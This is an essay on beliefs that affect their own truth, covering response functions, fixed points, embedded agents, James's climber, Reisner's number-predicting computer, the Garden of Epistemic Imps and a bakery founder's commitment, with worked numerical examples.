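# Beliefs that change their own truth: how an agent inside the world it models can reason about them

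## Beliefs that affect whether they are true

Some beliefs help determine whether they are true, though most, such as beliefs about tomorrow's rain, do not. A student who is sure she will fail an exam may spend the week worrying instead of studying, and then fail. If she had been more confident, she might have studied and passed. The example comes from *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the essay in which the sociologist Robert Merton gave such beliefs their name.

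The student's chance of passing depends partly on what she ends up believing about it, so she has trouble following the usual advice to fit her beliefs to the evidence. Sociologists, economists, philosophers and computer scientists have all encountered this problem, mostly under different names.

A *credence* is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A belief is *self-fulfilling* if someone's holding it makes it true or more likely to be true, and *self-defeating* if someone's holding it makes it false or more likely to be false. Merton defined the self-fulfilling prophecy more narrowly, as one that begins as "a false definition of the situation" and then provokes the behaviour that makes it true, as when a rumour of insolvency ruins a solvent bank. He mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", only in a footnote. The wider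 sense is now common. LessWrong's *Self Fulfilling/Refuting Prophecies*, a glossary page on a discussion forum, also includes beliefs that nobody voices, such as a person's private belief that she is confident.

### The response function

How strongly a belief affects its own truth can depend on how firmly the agent holds it. The *response function* f(p) is the chance of an event when the agent's credence in it, or its public forecast of it, is p. More confidence makes the event more likely where f rises and less likely where f falls. For tomorrow's rain, f is flat because the agent's confidence has no effect on the weather.

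Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the student's chance of passing rises linearly with her credence that she will pass, from 0.2 if she is certain of failing to 0.8 if she is certain of passing. Then f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p. A credence of 0.9 gives her a chance of 0.74, so she is overconfident, while a credence of 0.1 gives her a chance of 0.26, so she is underconfident. Her credence matches the chance it produces when p = 0.2 + 0.6p, so p = 0.5. A credence with f(p) = p is called a *fixed point*, and it stays accurate once the agent holds it.

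A belief is a fixed point if it is accurate when held, and self-fulfilling if holding it helps make it true. If a coin lands heads with probability 0.3 whatever anyone believes, then 0.3 is a fixed point but isn't self-fulfilling, because believing it doesn't affect the coin. The literature doesn't always make this distinction. For example, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, call any fixed point "self-fulfilling".

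The student could approach 0.5 by correcting her credence repeatedly. Starting at 0.9, she works out that her chance would be 0.74 and lowers her credence to that. Her chance is then 0.644, so she lowers her credence again. Each correction multiplies her distance from 0.5 by 0.6, whether she starts too high or too low. A fixed point is *attracting* if repeated correction moves nearby credences toward it, and *repelling* if it moves them away.

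A repelling point needs a steeper curve. Suppose a football team will lose if its players are all sure of losing and win if they are all sure of winning. Let the team's chance of winning be f(p) = 3p² − 2p³, where p is the players' shared credence in victory. This curve is S-shaped, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Subtracting p gives f(p) − p = −p(2p − 1)(p − 1), so the fixed points are 0, 0.5 and 1. Here is what repeated correction does on the two curves.

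| Corrections made | Student, starting at 0.9 | Team, starting at 0.6 | Team, starting at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.716 | 0.284 |
| 3 | 0.586 | 0.803 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.552 | 0.899 | 0.101 |
| 5 | 0.531 | 0.972 | 0.028 |
| 6 | 0.519 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

If a team believes its chance of winning is exactly 0.5, it is right and could hold that belief forever. But if it starts at 0.51, it finds that its chance is about 0.515, and it keeps raising its estimate until it is certain it will win.

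The slope of f explains the difference. Close to a fixed point, each correction multiplies the remaining gap by roughly the slope there. The student's curve has slope 0.6 everywhere, so gaps shrink. The team's curve has slope 6p(1 − p), which is 1.5 at the middle point, so gaps grow, and 0 at the two ends, so gaps close very fast. A negative slope makes the credence jump back and forth across the fixed point. For example, with the self-defeating curve f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, corrections starting from 0.9 give 0.26, 0.644 and 0.414, and approach 0.5. If the downward slope is steeper than −1, the jumps grow and the credence never settles near the fixed point.

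If f is continuous, a fixed point always exists. At p = 0 the curve can't be below the diagonal line f(p) = p, and at p = 1 it can't be above it, so an unbroken curve must meet the diagonal somewhere. With more than two possible outcomes, the same conclusion requires Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. If the curve's steepness is also at most some constant less than 1 everywhere, Banach's theorem guarantees that there is only one fixed point. The existence result settled an old argument in economics. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) recounts that Oskar Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that correct public predictions of social events were impossible, and that in 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, used Brouwer's theorem to show that they exist.

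Knowing that an accurate forecast exists is not much help when there are several. Heitzig imagines a startup founder who asks a forecasting system for her chance of success, knowing that her investors will read the answer too. Announcing 0.1 would make her chance 0.1, and announcing 0.9 would make it 0.9. Announcing 0.8 would also make itself true, but that answer is unstable, like 0.5 for the football team. The system can't use accuracy to choose between these answers, since all of them are accurate. Whichever one it reports, it sets her company's chance of success, which she never asked it to do.

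The table assumes that the agent knows f(p), but real forecasters can usually see only whether the event happened. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) describes a model by Bouchaud and Farmer that drops this assumption. The chance of an event is an S-shaped function of the average credence of many traders, who learn from outcomes and discount the distant past at a rate λ. Occasionally a trader makes an error, or dies and is replaced by a newcomer with random opinions. Average belief appears to converge to a fixed point, but occasionally it suddenly reverses. These crises occur at a rate of about λe^(−A/λ), where A is a constant, so halving λ from A/5 to A/10 makes them about 300 times rarer but does not eliminate them. In this model, beliefs therefore stay near an "attracting" fixed point for a long time, but not permanently.

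### How a belief reaches the fact

Two situations can have the same response function but work quite differently. The most familiar way for a belief to make itself true is through the agent's own actions. "I will go to the beach this evening" is true if the speaker goes, which is largely up to her. This example comes from a reader's comment on *Bayesian Probability Is for Things That Are Space-like Separated from You*, a short post by Scott Garrabrant, who works on the theory of rational agents. The commenter also gives two cases in which acting on a belief may not make it true. Believing that hard study will get you into a university may make you study hard, but you may still not be good enough. And a man who wrongly believes he is a master brain surgeon may talk his way into an operating theatre, but his belief doesn't make him more likely to operate well.

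Over a longer period, action can produce something like the football team's curve. *On decision-prediction fixed points* gives the example of people who think they are competent, so they expect practice to help, practise, and become competent. People who think they are incompetent see no point in trying and get worse, so both groups turn out to be right about themselves.

A belief can also act through the body, without any decision. Another of Garrabrant's readers argues that beliefs about oneself ("I am attractive") show up as muscle tension, which affects the body directly and then shows in body language. The commenter offers no measurements, so this is only a plausible mechanism. In *Surfing Uncertainty*, the philosopher Andy Clark defends a theory that goes much further. It holds that the brain lifts an arm by strongly predicting that the arm is up, and the muscles then move it to match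 the prediction.

Other people's reactions matter most once a forecast is public. Merton observed that predicting a bank's collapse can bring it about, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. Whether reactions make the predicted outcome more or less likely depends on who hears the forecast. According to *Price as Focal Point* (2026), an analysis of prediction markets (where people bet on future events), rising odds can lead donors, journalists and officials to act as though an outcome were coming, which makes it more likely. But if victory looks inevitable, the favourite's supporters may stay at home, or the other side may mobilise.

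Finally, a statement can be about the belief itself. Garrabrant's example is "You assign probability less than 1/2 to this sentence." The credence settles the truth of this sentence by logic alone, with no physical or social process in between. One of his readers recalls a prediction-market game whose organisers told players that the best strategy was always to write down their true probability. Players could break the game by opening a market on whether that market's last bet would be under 50%.

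### Agents outside the world and inside it

Standard theories of rational belief did not deal with this earlier partly because they describe an agent who stands outside the world. The purest example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. AIXI sends actions to an environment and receives observations and rewards. It spreads its credence over every environment that a computer program could produce, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments it considers contains AIXI.

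*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses the buttons, and can hold every possible version of the game in his head without thinking about himself. Emmy acts in the real world. She is an *embedded agent*, meaning that she is part of the world she models, so her model must include herself. She has no clearly defined input and output channels, is smaller than the world she has to understand, can reason about and change herself, and is made of the same sort of parts as everything else.

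Alexei's beliefs affect the game only through the buttons he presses. He can always consider what would happen if he pressed left or right, without needing a credence about which button he will press. Emmy can't separate her beliefs from the world in this way, because her action is part of the world she is trying to predict. So are her facial expression and her published forecasts, and other people may respond to any of them. Demski and Garrabrant compare her to someone drawing a map of an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and build the road to prove it wrong.

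Recent work tries to include the agent in its own model of the world from the start. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines "embedded Bayesian agents", which predict their own behaviour jointly with that of their environment. Such an agent can treat its own actions as evidence about what others will do, and their actions as evidence about what it will do.

### What Bayesian updating takes for granted

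The standard theory of how credences should change is Bayesian. The agent starts with credences in several hypotheses, sees some evidence, raises its credence in the hypotheses that made the evidence likely, and lowers the rest. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to each event, and that probability does not depend on the agent's credence. Demski (2023), in *FixDT*, puts this in terms of functions: an ordinary starting distribution is the special case in which the response function is constant. (The decision theory that he builds on this idea comes up below, with the robot.)

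Garrabrant claims that Bayesian probability is only for things "space-like separated" from the agent. The phrase comes from relativity, where it describes events too far apart for any signal to connect them, but he defines past and future by influence rather than physical time. He treats the world as a network of nodes, one of which is the agent, with arrows showing what influences what. Anything with a path of arrows to the agent is in its past, and the agent can observe it. Anything the agent has a path to is in its future, and the agent has some control over it. Everything else is space-like separated. The usual defence of Bayesian reasoning is that anyone who departs from it could have predicted better in every possible world. This defence compares different credences while keeping the world fixed, which doesn't work for things in the agent's future because they can change with its credence.

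If the student's chance of passing were 0.6 whatever she believed, a credence of 0.6 would be better than one of 0.9. But on her actual curve, her chance is 0.56 if her credence is 0.6 and 0.74 if her credence is 0.9, so the two credences are no longer rival descriptions of the same chance.

One reader of the post called the restriction wrong at every level. He wrote that the theorems behind probability theory do not mention time, that an agent whose beliefs affect an event can include itself in the model, and that most of the future, such as the date on which the Sun will expand, does not depend on what anyone believes. He is right about the Sun, but the restriction doesn't cover that case, because the Sun's expansion is not in our future in Garrabrant's sense. Including the agent in the model is a better reply, and it is enough for the student, because the model gives her f, which has one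 fixed point. For the football team, the model gives an f with three fixed points, and Bayes' rule doesn't determine which one to adopt. I think the restriction is best read as a claim that Bayes' rule leaves this choice open, which the objection does not refute.

### The cases ahead

The eight cases that follow differ mainly in the shape of f and in who can respond to the credence. For a climber facing a dangerous leap, f rises with credence, and the climber has to settle on a belief before the decisive evidence exists. The founder of a bakery knows that most new bakeries fail, and the question is whether she can commit fully to a plan without predicting that it will succeed. For a statement about one's own credence, f can jump over the diagonal, which leaves no stable belief. For a cure that works if the patient believes in it, Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that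 a suitable reasoner must adopt one particular belief.

In the bank-run forecast, several predictions would each come true if made, and the forecaster's reward may favour one of them or even an inaccurate prediction. A robot whose motor follows its beliefs also has several stable beliefs, but it may pick the one with the best outcome if it can learn which beliefs are stable. In the case of the option never tried, a false belief survives because it stops the agent from running the test that would refute it. The last case concerns language models, computer programs that learn from huge collections of text. Some of that text contains predictions about how AI systems behave, and a model that learns from it may come to behave as predicted.

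## The climber's leap: believing before the evidence is in

In *The Sentiment of Rationality*, William James imagines that he is climbing in the Alps and gets stuck where the only escape is "a terrible leap". He has never made such a jump, so he has no evidence that he can. If hope and confidence make him sure he will succeed, they will steady his feet for a jump he might otherwise have been unable to make. If he is afraid, or has just read *The Ethics of Belief* and thinks it sinful to act on an unverified assumption, he will hesitate until he is exhausted, jump in despair and fall.

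In his 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief*, the mathematician William Clifford held that it is always wrong to believe anything on insufficient evidence. Philosophers now call views of this kind *evidentialism*. James, an American philosopher and psychologist, thought the climber was a counterexample. The climber will survive if he believes that he will succeed and die if he believes that he will fail, so either belief would turn out to be true. James concludes that the climber should therefore believe what he hopes for, because that belief benefits him.

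### What the climber's evidence supports

James doesn't give probabilities, so suppose the climber has a 0.9 chance of success if he believes he will succeed and a 0.3 chance if he doesn't, and that he knows this. He still doesn't know how likely he is to succeed, because that depends on whether he will have that belief. If q is the chance that he will, his evidence supports a credence in success of 0.9q + 0.3(1 − q), or 0.3 + 0.6q.

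A friend watching through binoculars can use this formula easily. If she thinks the climber is as likely to find his nerve as to lose it, she sets q = 0.5 and gives him a 0.6 chance. The climber has a harder time because q describes the outcome of the reasoning he is doing.

Suppose the climber is careful and will believe he will succeed only if his evidence puts the chance at 0.8 or more. The formula reaches 0.8 when q is 5/6. If he starts by guessing that q is 0.9, his evidence supports a chance of 0.84, so he will believe. Then q is really 1, and his chance is 0.9. If he starts by guessing that q is 0.8, his evidence supports only 0.78, so he won't believe. Then q is really 0, and his chance is 0.3. Both lines of reasoning end in a credence that matches the facts, but a small difference in his first guess at q decides which one he follows and probably whether he survives.

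The response function f is 0.3 for any credence below 0.8 and 0.9 for any credence above it, so its two fixed points are 0.3 and 0.9. The friend's figure of 0.6 isn't a fixed point, because if the climber adopted it, he would fall short of believing and his chance of making the leap would be 0.3.

In *Rational Feedback*, Reaber argues that a rational agent in such a case must always be at a fixed point. The argument uses the Principal Principle, David Lewis's rule that if you know the chance of an event, your credence in it should equal that chance. Suppose the climber's credence is c. He knows this, and he knows that a climber with credence c has a chance of f(c). By Lewis's rule, his credence should be f(c), so c = f(c). The argument assumes that the climber knows exactly what his credence is and what time it is, and Reaber admits that these are strong assumptions.

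This rules out 0.6 but, as with the football team, Bayesian updating doesn't choose between the remaining fixed points. Its answer, which Reaber calls "frustratingly uninformative", is that the climber should end up at whichever fixed point his updating takes him to. But to update correctly on the news that his success depends on his belief, he already needs a view about how he will react to that news, which is part of what the updating was supposed to give him.

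One could add a special rule, such as "choose the fixed point nearest to 0.5", which would give the climber 0.3, or "choose the one farthest from 0.5", which would give 0.9. Reaber points out that neither rule can choose between two fixed points equally far from 0.5. The rules also fit badly with learning from experience. If a climber has found his nerve on twenty earlier leaps, that seems to be a reason to expect it again, whatever the distances from 0.5.

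### Permission and bootstrapping

If the evidence doesn't settle what the climber should believe, perhaps the climber may choose. Several philosophers take this view, including David Velleman, whose theory of intention comes up in the discussion of the bakery founder. They reason that if you know a belief would be true once you held it, you can't make a mistake by adopting it.

Andrew Reisner devised a case that tests this thought without the distraction of danger or hope. Selim Berker's seminar handout *Do Self-Fulfilling Beliefs Refute Evidentialism?* (2017) sets it out. Alice sits in front of a screen connected to a computer that reads her beliefs perfectly, and she has to predict which number will appear. If she believes that the number will be n, the computer shows n/2 + 1 when n is zero or more, and n/2 − 1 when n is negative. If she has no belief of this form, or several, it shows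 16. The number appears after a one-minute delay, and if she changes her mind in that time, the computer scans her again. Alice knows all of this.

If Alice believes that 16 will appear, the computer prepares to show 9. If she notices this and switches to 9, it prepares to show 5.5. Each correction halves her distance from 2, which is the only non-negative number that the computer will show if she believes it. The only such negative number is −2.

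Reisner argues that Alice has no evidence about which number will appear, because the number depends on what she will believe and she has no evidence about that. Yet it seems permissible for her to believe that the number will be 2, or that it will be −2, but not that it will be any other number. He adds that it is not permissible for her to suspend judgment either. If he is right, something other than evidence gives her a reason to believe, and evidentialism is false.

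Berker points out that Reisner hasn't shown that Alice must have any opinion about the number. She could also believe only that "16, 2 or −2 will appear". The computer doesn't count this as a prediction of a single number, so it shows 16, and she is right. Berker even questions whether she has to reach a stable belief. Perhaps she should first suspend judgment, then notice that she has done so and believe in 16, then notice that and believe in 9, and continue until she gives up and starts again. James's climber wouldn't have time to keep changing his mind like this.

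A more basic objection goes back to Paul Grice's discussion of intention. Normally a person forms a belief because of evidence he already has. When a belief is self-fulfilling, the main evidence for it is that the person holds it. This evidence doesn't exist until he has formed the belief, so he can't have formed the belief because of it. Many philosophers have followed Grice in calling this an illegitimate kind of *bootstrapping*, after the impossible feat of lifting yourself by your own bootstraps.

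Berker describes how Alice's reasons change once she believes in 2. Beforehand, her reason for believing in 2 is that the belief would be true if she held it. Afterward, her reason is that she does hold the belief, which makes it true, and her earlier reason for believing in −2 has disappeared. Many philosophers think that a consideration is a reason for a belief only if someone could hold the belief for that reason. On that view, it is doubtful that her first reason for believing in 2 was ever a real one.

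The charge of bootstrapping is right that the climber can't begin with "I will succeed, because I believe that I will", since he doesn't believe it yet. But the charge doesn't apply to "if I believed that I would succeed, I probably would", which is true beforehand and which he can know without assuming anything about what he will believe. However, he also knows that if he believed that he would fail, he probably would. Once he is confident, he can observe his own confidence and conclude, on good evidence, that his chance is 0.9. The objection therefore concerns how he could reach the belief, and doesn't show that he should give it up once he has it.

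### A true belief, or the truth

Gregory Antill has written about this gap between the two stages for several years. *The Ethics of Self-Fulfilling Belief* (Antill, 2016) counts a belief as self-fulfilling only if holding it is enough to make it true, which is a narrower definition than the one used here.

In Antill's main example, an eccentric rich man will give you a million dollars if you believe that you will be a millionaire. Suppose you have no other way to become one. Then you will be a millionaire if and only if you believe you will. Antill points out that because you would be correct either way, you have no reason to believe rather than disbelieve.

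In a 2019 article, he went further and argued that the evidence doesn't support suspending judgment either. People usually suspend judgment when the evidence doesn't decide a question, as with a coin that nobody has tossed. Here, suspending judgment would itself decide the question, because a person who does so doesn't believe that she will be a millionaire, and so she doesn't get the money. Antill concludes that we should stop thinking of deliberation as a function that takes in evidence and returns the appropriate attitude. He argues that the bootstrapping objection gets its force from that model.

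When the evidence doesn't settle a matter, the permissive view lets you choose whichever belief is more useful. Antill argues in *Epistemic freedom revisited* (2018) that this confuses the aim of acquiring a true belief with the aim of believing what is true. Usually you can't show that you would achieve the first without achieving the second. For example, the only way to be sure that your belief about tomorrow's train would be true is to find out when the train leaves. But with the rich man's offer, you can be certain of ending up with a true belief and still have no idea whether you will be a millionaire.

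Suppose a friend asks whether you are going to be rich. You could correctly reply that whatever you come to believe about it will be true, but that wouldn't answer her question. Antill thinks deliberation about what to believe has to answer it. When people ask themselves whether to believe something, they normally end up asking whether it is true. If belief aims at answering that question, he argues, then adopting a self-fulfilling belief for its usefulness is both impermissible and impossible.

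He also points out that this freedom would be unusual. Some philosophers hold that two people with the same evidence can reasonably disagree, or that one person can choose between two reasonable ways of weighing evidence. But almost nobody holds that a single rule, applied to one person in one situation, can permit either believing a claim or disbelieving it. Antill accepts, however, that someone who thinks belief aims only at acquiring true beliefs can allow this, so his argument depends on which aim is right.

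The claim of impossibility takes up an older debate about whether people can believe at will. Bernard Williams argued that they can't, since a belief acquired without regard to its truth wouldn't be a belief. Rik Peels answered that self-fulfilling beliefs are an exception, because a person can choose one while still caring whether it is true. *“Believing at will is possible” – or is it?* holds that Peels's argument fails even after two large concessions to him. The dispute matters less to James than it may appear to, because his climber doesn't decide to be sure of himself. Hope makes him sure, and James claims that he shouldn't fight that hope.

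Antill's own answer is close to James's. In the dissertation he argues that when a belief is self-fulfilling, you ought to believe whatever would be best if it were true. He separates *pragmatic* reasons, which show that it would be good to have a belief, from *optimistic* reasons, which show that it would be good if the belief were true. If someone offered the climber's family a fortune if he expected to fall, he would have a pragmatic reason to expect it but no optimistic one, since falling would still be bad. Antill argues that optimistic reasons can bear on truth. When you see that what happens depends on what you believe will happen, you can decide what will happen, and the proper basis for a decision is what would be best. On this view, the climber ought to believe he will succeed because success would be good.

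This avoids choosing a belief merely because it is useful, but "decide" is a strong word for what the climber does. With the rich man's offer, the belief guarantees the result, whereas the climber who believes in himself still has a one in ten chance of dying. At most he can decide that his chance of getting across will be 0.9, not that he will get across.

### Adding a disjunct

The permissive view rests on the plausible principle that if a claim is likely to be true once you believe it, it is rational to believe it. Marxen argues in *Closing the Case on Self-Fulfilling Beliefs* that this conflicts with another plausible principle, that if it is rational to believe P, it is rational to believe "P or Q" for any Q. For example, if it is rational to believe that the meeting is on Tuesday, it is rational to believe that it is on Tuesday or Wednesday. Philosophers call rules of this type *closure*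 principles.

We can use the climber's numbers to reconstruct the clash. Let P be "I will clear the gap", and let Q be "a rescue party will reach me in time if I fall short and cling on". Suppose Q has probability 0.05 and is independent of everything else.

1. If the climber believes P, its chance is 0.9. By the permissive principle, P is rational to believe.
2. By the closure principle, "P or Q" is also rational to believe.
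3. Suppose the climber believes "P or Q" without believing P. The weaker belief doesn't steady his feet, so the chance of P stays at 0.3.
4. The chance that P and Q are both false is then 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665, so the chance of "P or Q" is only 0.335.
5. It isn't rational to believe something that is unlikely on the evidence and would remain unlikely if one believed it. So "P or Q" is not rational to believe, which contradicts step 2.

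Step 5 assumes that the climber won't come to believe P, and it adds another assumption that few people would dispute. The odd result comes from step 4. In any one situation, "P or Q" is at least as likely as P. But believing P puts the climber in a different situation from believing only "P or Q", so P has a chance of 0.9 in the first situation and "P or Q" has a chance of 0.335 in the second.

Marxen keeps closure and gives up the permissive principle. He concludes that rationality is a guide to what is true independently of our believing it, and was never a guide to acquiring true beliefs. His conclusion is close to Antill's distinction, but he derives it from a conflict between principles rather than from a theory of what belief aims at.

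Silva (2023), by contrast, argues in *Self-Fulfilling Beliefs* that at least some self-fulfilling beliefs are rational to form and keep without strong evidence, and that this is compatible with a compelling closure principle. If he is right, rational belief does not require sufficient evidence. In *Knowledge-First Evidentialism and the Dilemmas of Self-Impact*, Eyal Tal and Silva treat self-fulfilling and self-defeating beliefs as a joint challenge. They observe that when beliefs would be self-fulfilling, we seem to lack a reason to prefer any one of them, and when they would be self-defeating, we seem to lack sufficient reason for any belief at all.

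A defender of permission can make the two principles compatible by limiting closure to what a person may infer from a belief he already holds. If the climber believes P and then adds "P or Q", his confidence is still in place, so the chance that the second belief is true is 1 − 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.905, and the inference is safe. Trouble arises only if he uses the permission to believe "P or Q" without also believing P. But this reply weakens closure, which would ordinarily let a person with good evidence that the meeting is on Tuesday believe that it is on Tuesday or Wednesday without first believing that it is on Tuesday.

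Marxen's second argument in *On the Epistemic Rationality and Significance of Self-Fulfilling Beliefs* doesn't involve closure. It starts from the idea that if it is rational for you to believe something, it is rational for you to act as if it is probably true. The word "probably" matters because you can rationally believe something without being willing to act as if it were certain. A woman may rationally believe that she was born in England, because her parents told her so, but be unwilling to risk her home to win a dollar by betting on it.

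He then describes Friedrich, who keeps careful records of his workdays. Terrible days are rare, and almost all of them happen because Friedrich firmly believes in the morning that the day will be terrible, and the belief depresses him. He has strong reason to think he won't believe this today. If today were probably going to be terrible, he ought to book his therapist for tomorrow's lunch hour, cancel a lunch with his inflexible in-laws and buy them an expensive gift certificate. But the day will probably be fine, so it would be absurd to do these things. It therefore isn't rational for him to believe the day will be terrible, even though the belief would almost certainly come true.

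This is a convincing counterexample to the permissive principle, but Friedrich differs from the climber in an important way. Friedrich has good evidence that he won't form the belief, which is why acting on it would be foolish, while the climber hasn't settled whether he will believe. Marxen's argument is about claims whose probability is below about 0.2 on the agent's evidence but would be above about 0.8 if the agent believed them. The climber's evidence never supports less than 0.3. Even if doubt cut his chance to 0.1, his evidence would support 0.1 + 0.8q, which is below 0.2 only if q, the probability that he will believe, is below 1/8. Marxen shows that a belief isn't rational just because it would come true if the agent held it, but he doesn't show that the climber's confidence would be irrational.

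A 2021 paper in the journal *Ratio* agrees with Marxen that rationality is about more than forming true beliefs, and uses this to argue that a body of evidence never permits two attitudes to the same claim. It argues that self-fulfilling beliefs are only apparent counterexamples, because epistemic rationality (the kind that concerns evidence and truth) has the job of tracking mind-independent truths and so doesn't govern how people form such beliefs. In support, it claims that forming a self-fulfilling belief feels different from forming an ordinary one, follows different norms and has a different relation to evidence.

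"Mind-independent" has to mean independent of the particular belief, since otherwise the rules of evidence wouldn't apply to a person's belief that she has a headache either. On that reading, the proposal gives James much of what he wanted. If the rules of evidence don't apply to the climber's confidence, Clifford's followers can't use them to condemn it and would need some other objection.

### The garden of imps

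Both Antill and Marxen deny that rationality is a matter of ending up with true beliefs. The climber's case gives a first sign of why. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between a credence and the truth, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. (The bank-run case returns to such scores as payments for forecasters.) With a credence of 0.9 and a chance of 0.9, the climber's expected penalty is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. With a credence of 0.3 and a chance of 0.3, it is 0.21. The higher credence therefore does better on accuracy alone, without counting the benefit of survival.

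Now suppose doubt is more dangerous, so that his chance of surviving without confidence is 0.05. If he doubts, and his credence is 0.05, his expected penalty is only 0.0475. A climber who cared only about accuracy should now prefer to doubt, because he can predict his death more reliably than his survival.

Hilary Greaves (2013) constructed a case in which aiming for accuracy leads to something worse than gloom. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, call it the most vexing of her examples. Emily is walking through the Garden of Epistemic Imps, and a child is playing on the grass in plain view in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and each may come out to play in a minute. They can read Emily's mind, and each will come out with chance 1 − c/2, where c is her credence that there is a child in front of her. So each has a 1/2 chance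 of coming out if she is certain of the child she can see, and all ten will come out if she is certain that no child is there.

Emily's penalty for the visible child is (1 − c)². For each of the other ten children, she does best by matching her credence to the chance, which leaves an expected penalty of (c/2)(1 − c/2). Her expected total penalty is therefore (1 − c)² + 10(c/2)(1 − c/2), which simplifies to 1 + 3c − 1.5c².

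| Credence in the visible child | Penalty for the visible child | Expected penalty for the other ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | 1.09 | 1.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.88 | 2.13 |
| 0.75 | 0.06 | 2.34 | 2.41 |
| 1 | 0.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

Emily's total inaccuracy keeps rising as her credence that there is a child in front of her goes from 0 to 1, so she does best by denying that the child is there. Philosophers call this an *epistemic bribe* because she accepts one obvious error in exchange for ten certainties.

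The size of the bribe depends on the number of hidden children. With four, Emily's expected total penalty is exactly 1 whatever she believes, and with fewer than four she does best by believing what she sees. Konek and Levinstein note that taking the bribe in this garden improves accuracy only on some measures, but that for any measure one can design a garden where it does. A logarithmic penalty, for example, is infinite for complete denial, but Emily would still do better with a credence of about 0.06 in the visible child (an expected penalty of about 4.2) than with a credence of 1 (about 6.9).

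The case threatens a research programme called *accuracy-first epistemology*. Its supporters hold that accuracy is the basic good that beliefs can have. From this they try to derive the rules of rational credence, including the laws of probability and Bayesian updating, by using decision theory with credences as the options and accuracy as the payoff. If Emily must deny what she sees to follow the same methods, either the payoff or the methods are flawed.

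Emily's bribe differs from the climber's confidence. If the climber becomes confident, his confidence is well matched to his chance of making the leap. If Emily takes the bribe, her belief about the visible child is false, and the accuracy she gains is in her other beliefs. So one could count a belief's own truth in its favour without also counting the truth of other beliefs it leads to. Antill reports that Berker has pointed out this narrower position, but objects that it lacks a motive, because if the goal is to have true beliefs, there is no reason why ten of them should not outweigh one.

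Reaber's requirement provides a motive that doesn't involve goals. The visible child is there whatever Emily believes, so f for that child is always 1, and the only fixed point is 1. With c = 1, each of the other children has a chance of 1/2, so her credence in each should be 1/2. This agrees with common sense, and she accepts the higher total of 2.5 because each of her credences matches the facts.

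Konek and Levinstein want to keep accuracy as the basic good and still condemn the bribe. They start from Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective writes "butter" when he buys margarine, the mistake is in her record. Actions are good when they make the world fit our desires, while beliefs are good when they fit the world, and a belief is no better for having caused the world to fit it.

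Konek and Levinstein conclude that Emily can ask two separate questions. The first is which credences it would be best to bring about. Bringing about credences is an act, so she should judge it by its effects, and they concede that taking the bribe is the best act if accuracy is all she wants. The second is which credences best fit the world as she takes it to be. To answer it, she compares the accuracy of different sets of credences from her present point of view, without supposing that she has adopted any of them and the children have reacted.

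Suppose Emily has taken the bribe, so she denies that the child is there and is certain that the other ten will come out. She can see that a set of credences assigning 1 to all eleven children is more accurate than hers. But if she tried to adopt it, the children would react and she would end up less accurate. Konek and Levinstein count that reaction against the act of switching, but not against the credences themselves. They say that rationality concerns how well her credences fit the world, so Emily is irrational to deny that the child is there, however much accuracy she gains by it.

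The reply gives the right verdict in the garden, and it escapes Marxen's objection about Friedrich, as Marxen says. But it changes what "accuracy first" means. The programme's supporters had promised that rational credences would be good means to accuracy, and under this reply Emily's rational credences are a worse means than her irrational ones. Carr (2019) argues that the programme's derivations of the laws of probability and of Bayesian updating work only with a non-consequentialist decision theory, one that doesn't judge credences by the consequences of holding them. Konek and Levinstein still call their theory consequentialist, because it ranks credences by how accurate they are. The disagreement is partly about the label, but either way, rationality under the theory no longer requires people to have the credences that would make them most accurate.

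The theory also does not settle which credence the climber should hold. A climber with a credence of 0.9 finds that 0.9 best fits the world as he takes it to be, and a climber with a credence of 0.3 finds the same about 0.3, so fit gives neither a reason to change. The theory does leave room for the act of becoming confident, which Konek and Levinstein would judge by its effects, like any other act. A climber who is still hesitating has an excellent practical reason to work up his courage, by recalling earlier climbs or by not looking down. If he becomes confident, his new belief will also match his evidence.

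## The bakery founder: committing to a plan without predicting success

James's climber had a single jump, and he could make it well only if he felt sure of himself. A woman opening a bakery has more time. She knows that most new bakeries fail, and that hers is much more likely to fail if she works at it half-heartedly. Can she commit fully to it while expecting it to close?

Anna Salamon thinks people can commit to a plan without predicting success, and explains how in *Believing In* (2024). At an early test session of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, she asked volunteers to write down something they believed. She was hoping for predictions, but they wrote "the environment", "kindness" and "respecting people". At first she thought they didn't know what a belief was. She later decided they had reported a different attitude, believing in something, which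 is as useful as prediction and has its own rules.

### Bets and pledges

Salamon compares a prediction to a bet on something that the belief doesn't affect, and believing *in* something to backing a project on Kickstarter, where people pledge money to projects that go ahead only if the pledges reach a target. "I believe in this bakery" means roughly that the speaker is putting resources into it and predicts that further resources, from her or from others, will bring good returns.

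The founder gains by keeping her commitment separate from her prediction, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the bakery has a 0.1 chance of lasting three years if she makes the minimum effort and a 0.4 chance if she makes a full effort, with the chance rising evenly in between. Its survival is worth 100 to her, and full effort costs her 20 more than the minimum. The extra effort adds 0.3 × 100 = 30 in expected value for a cost of 20, so she should make the full effort even though the bakery will probably fail.

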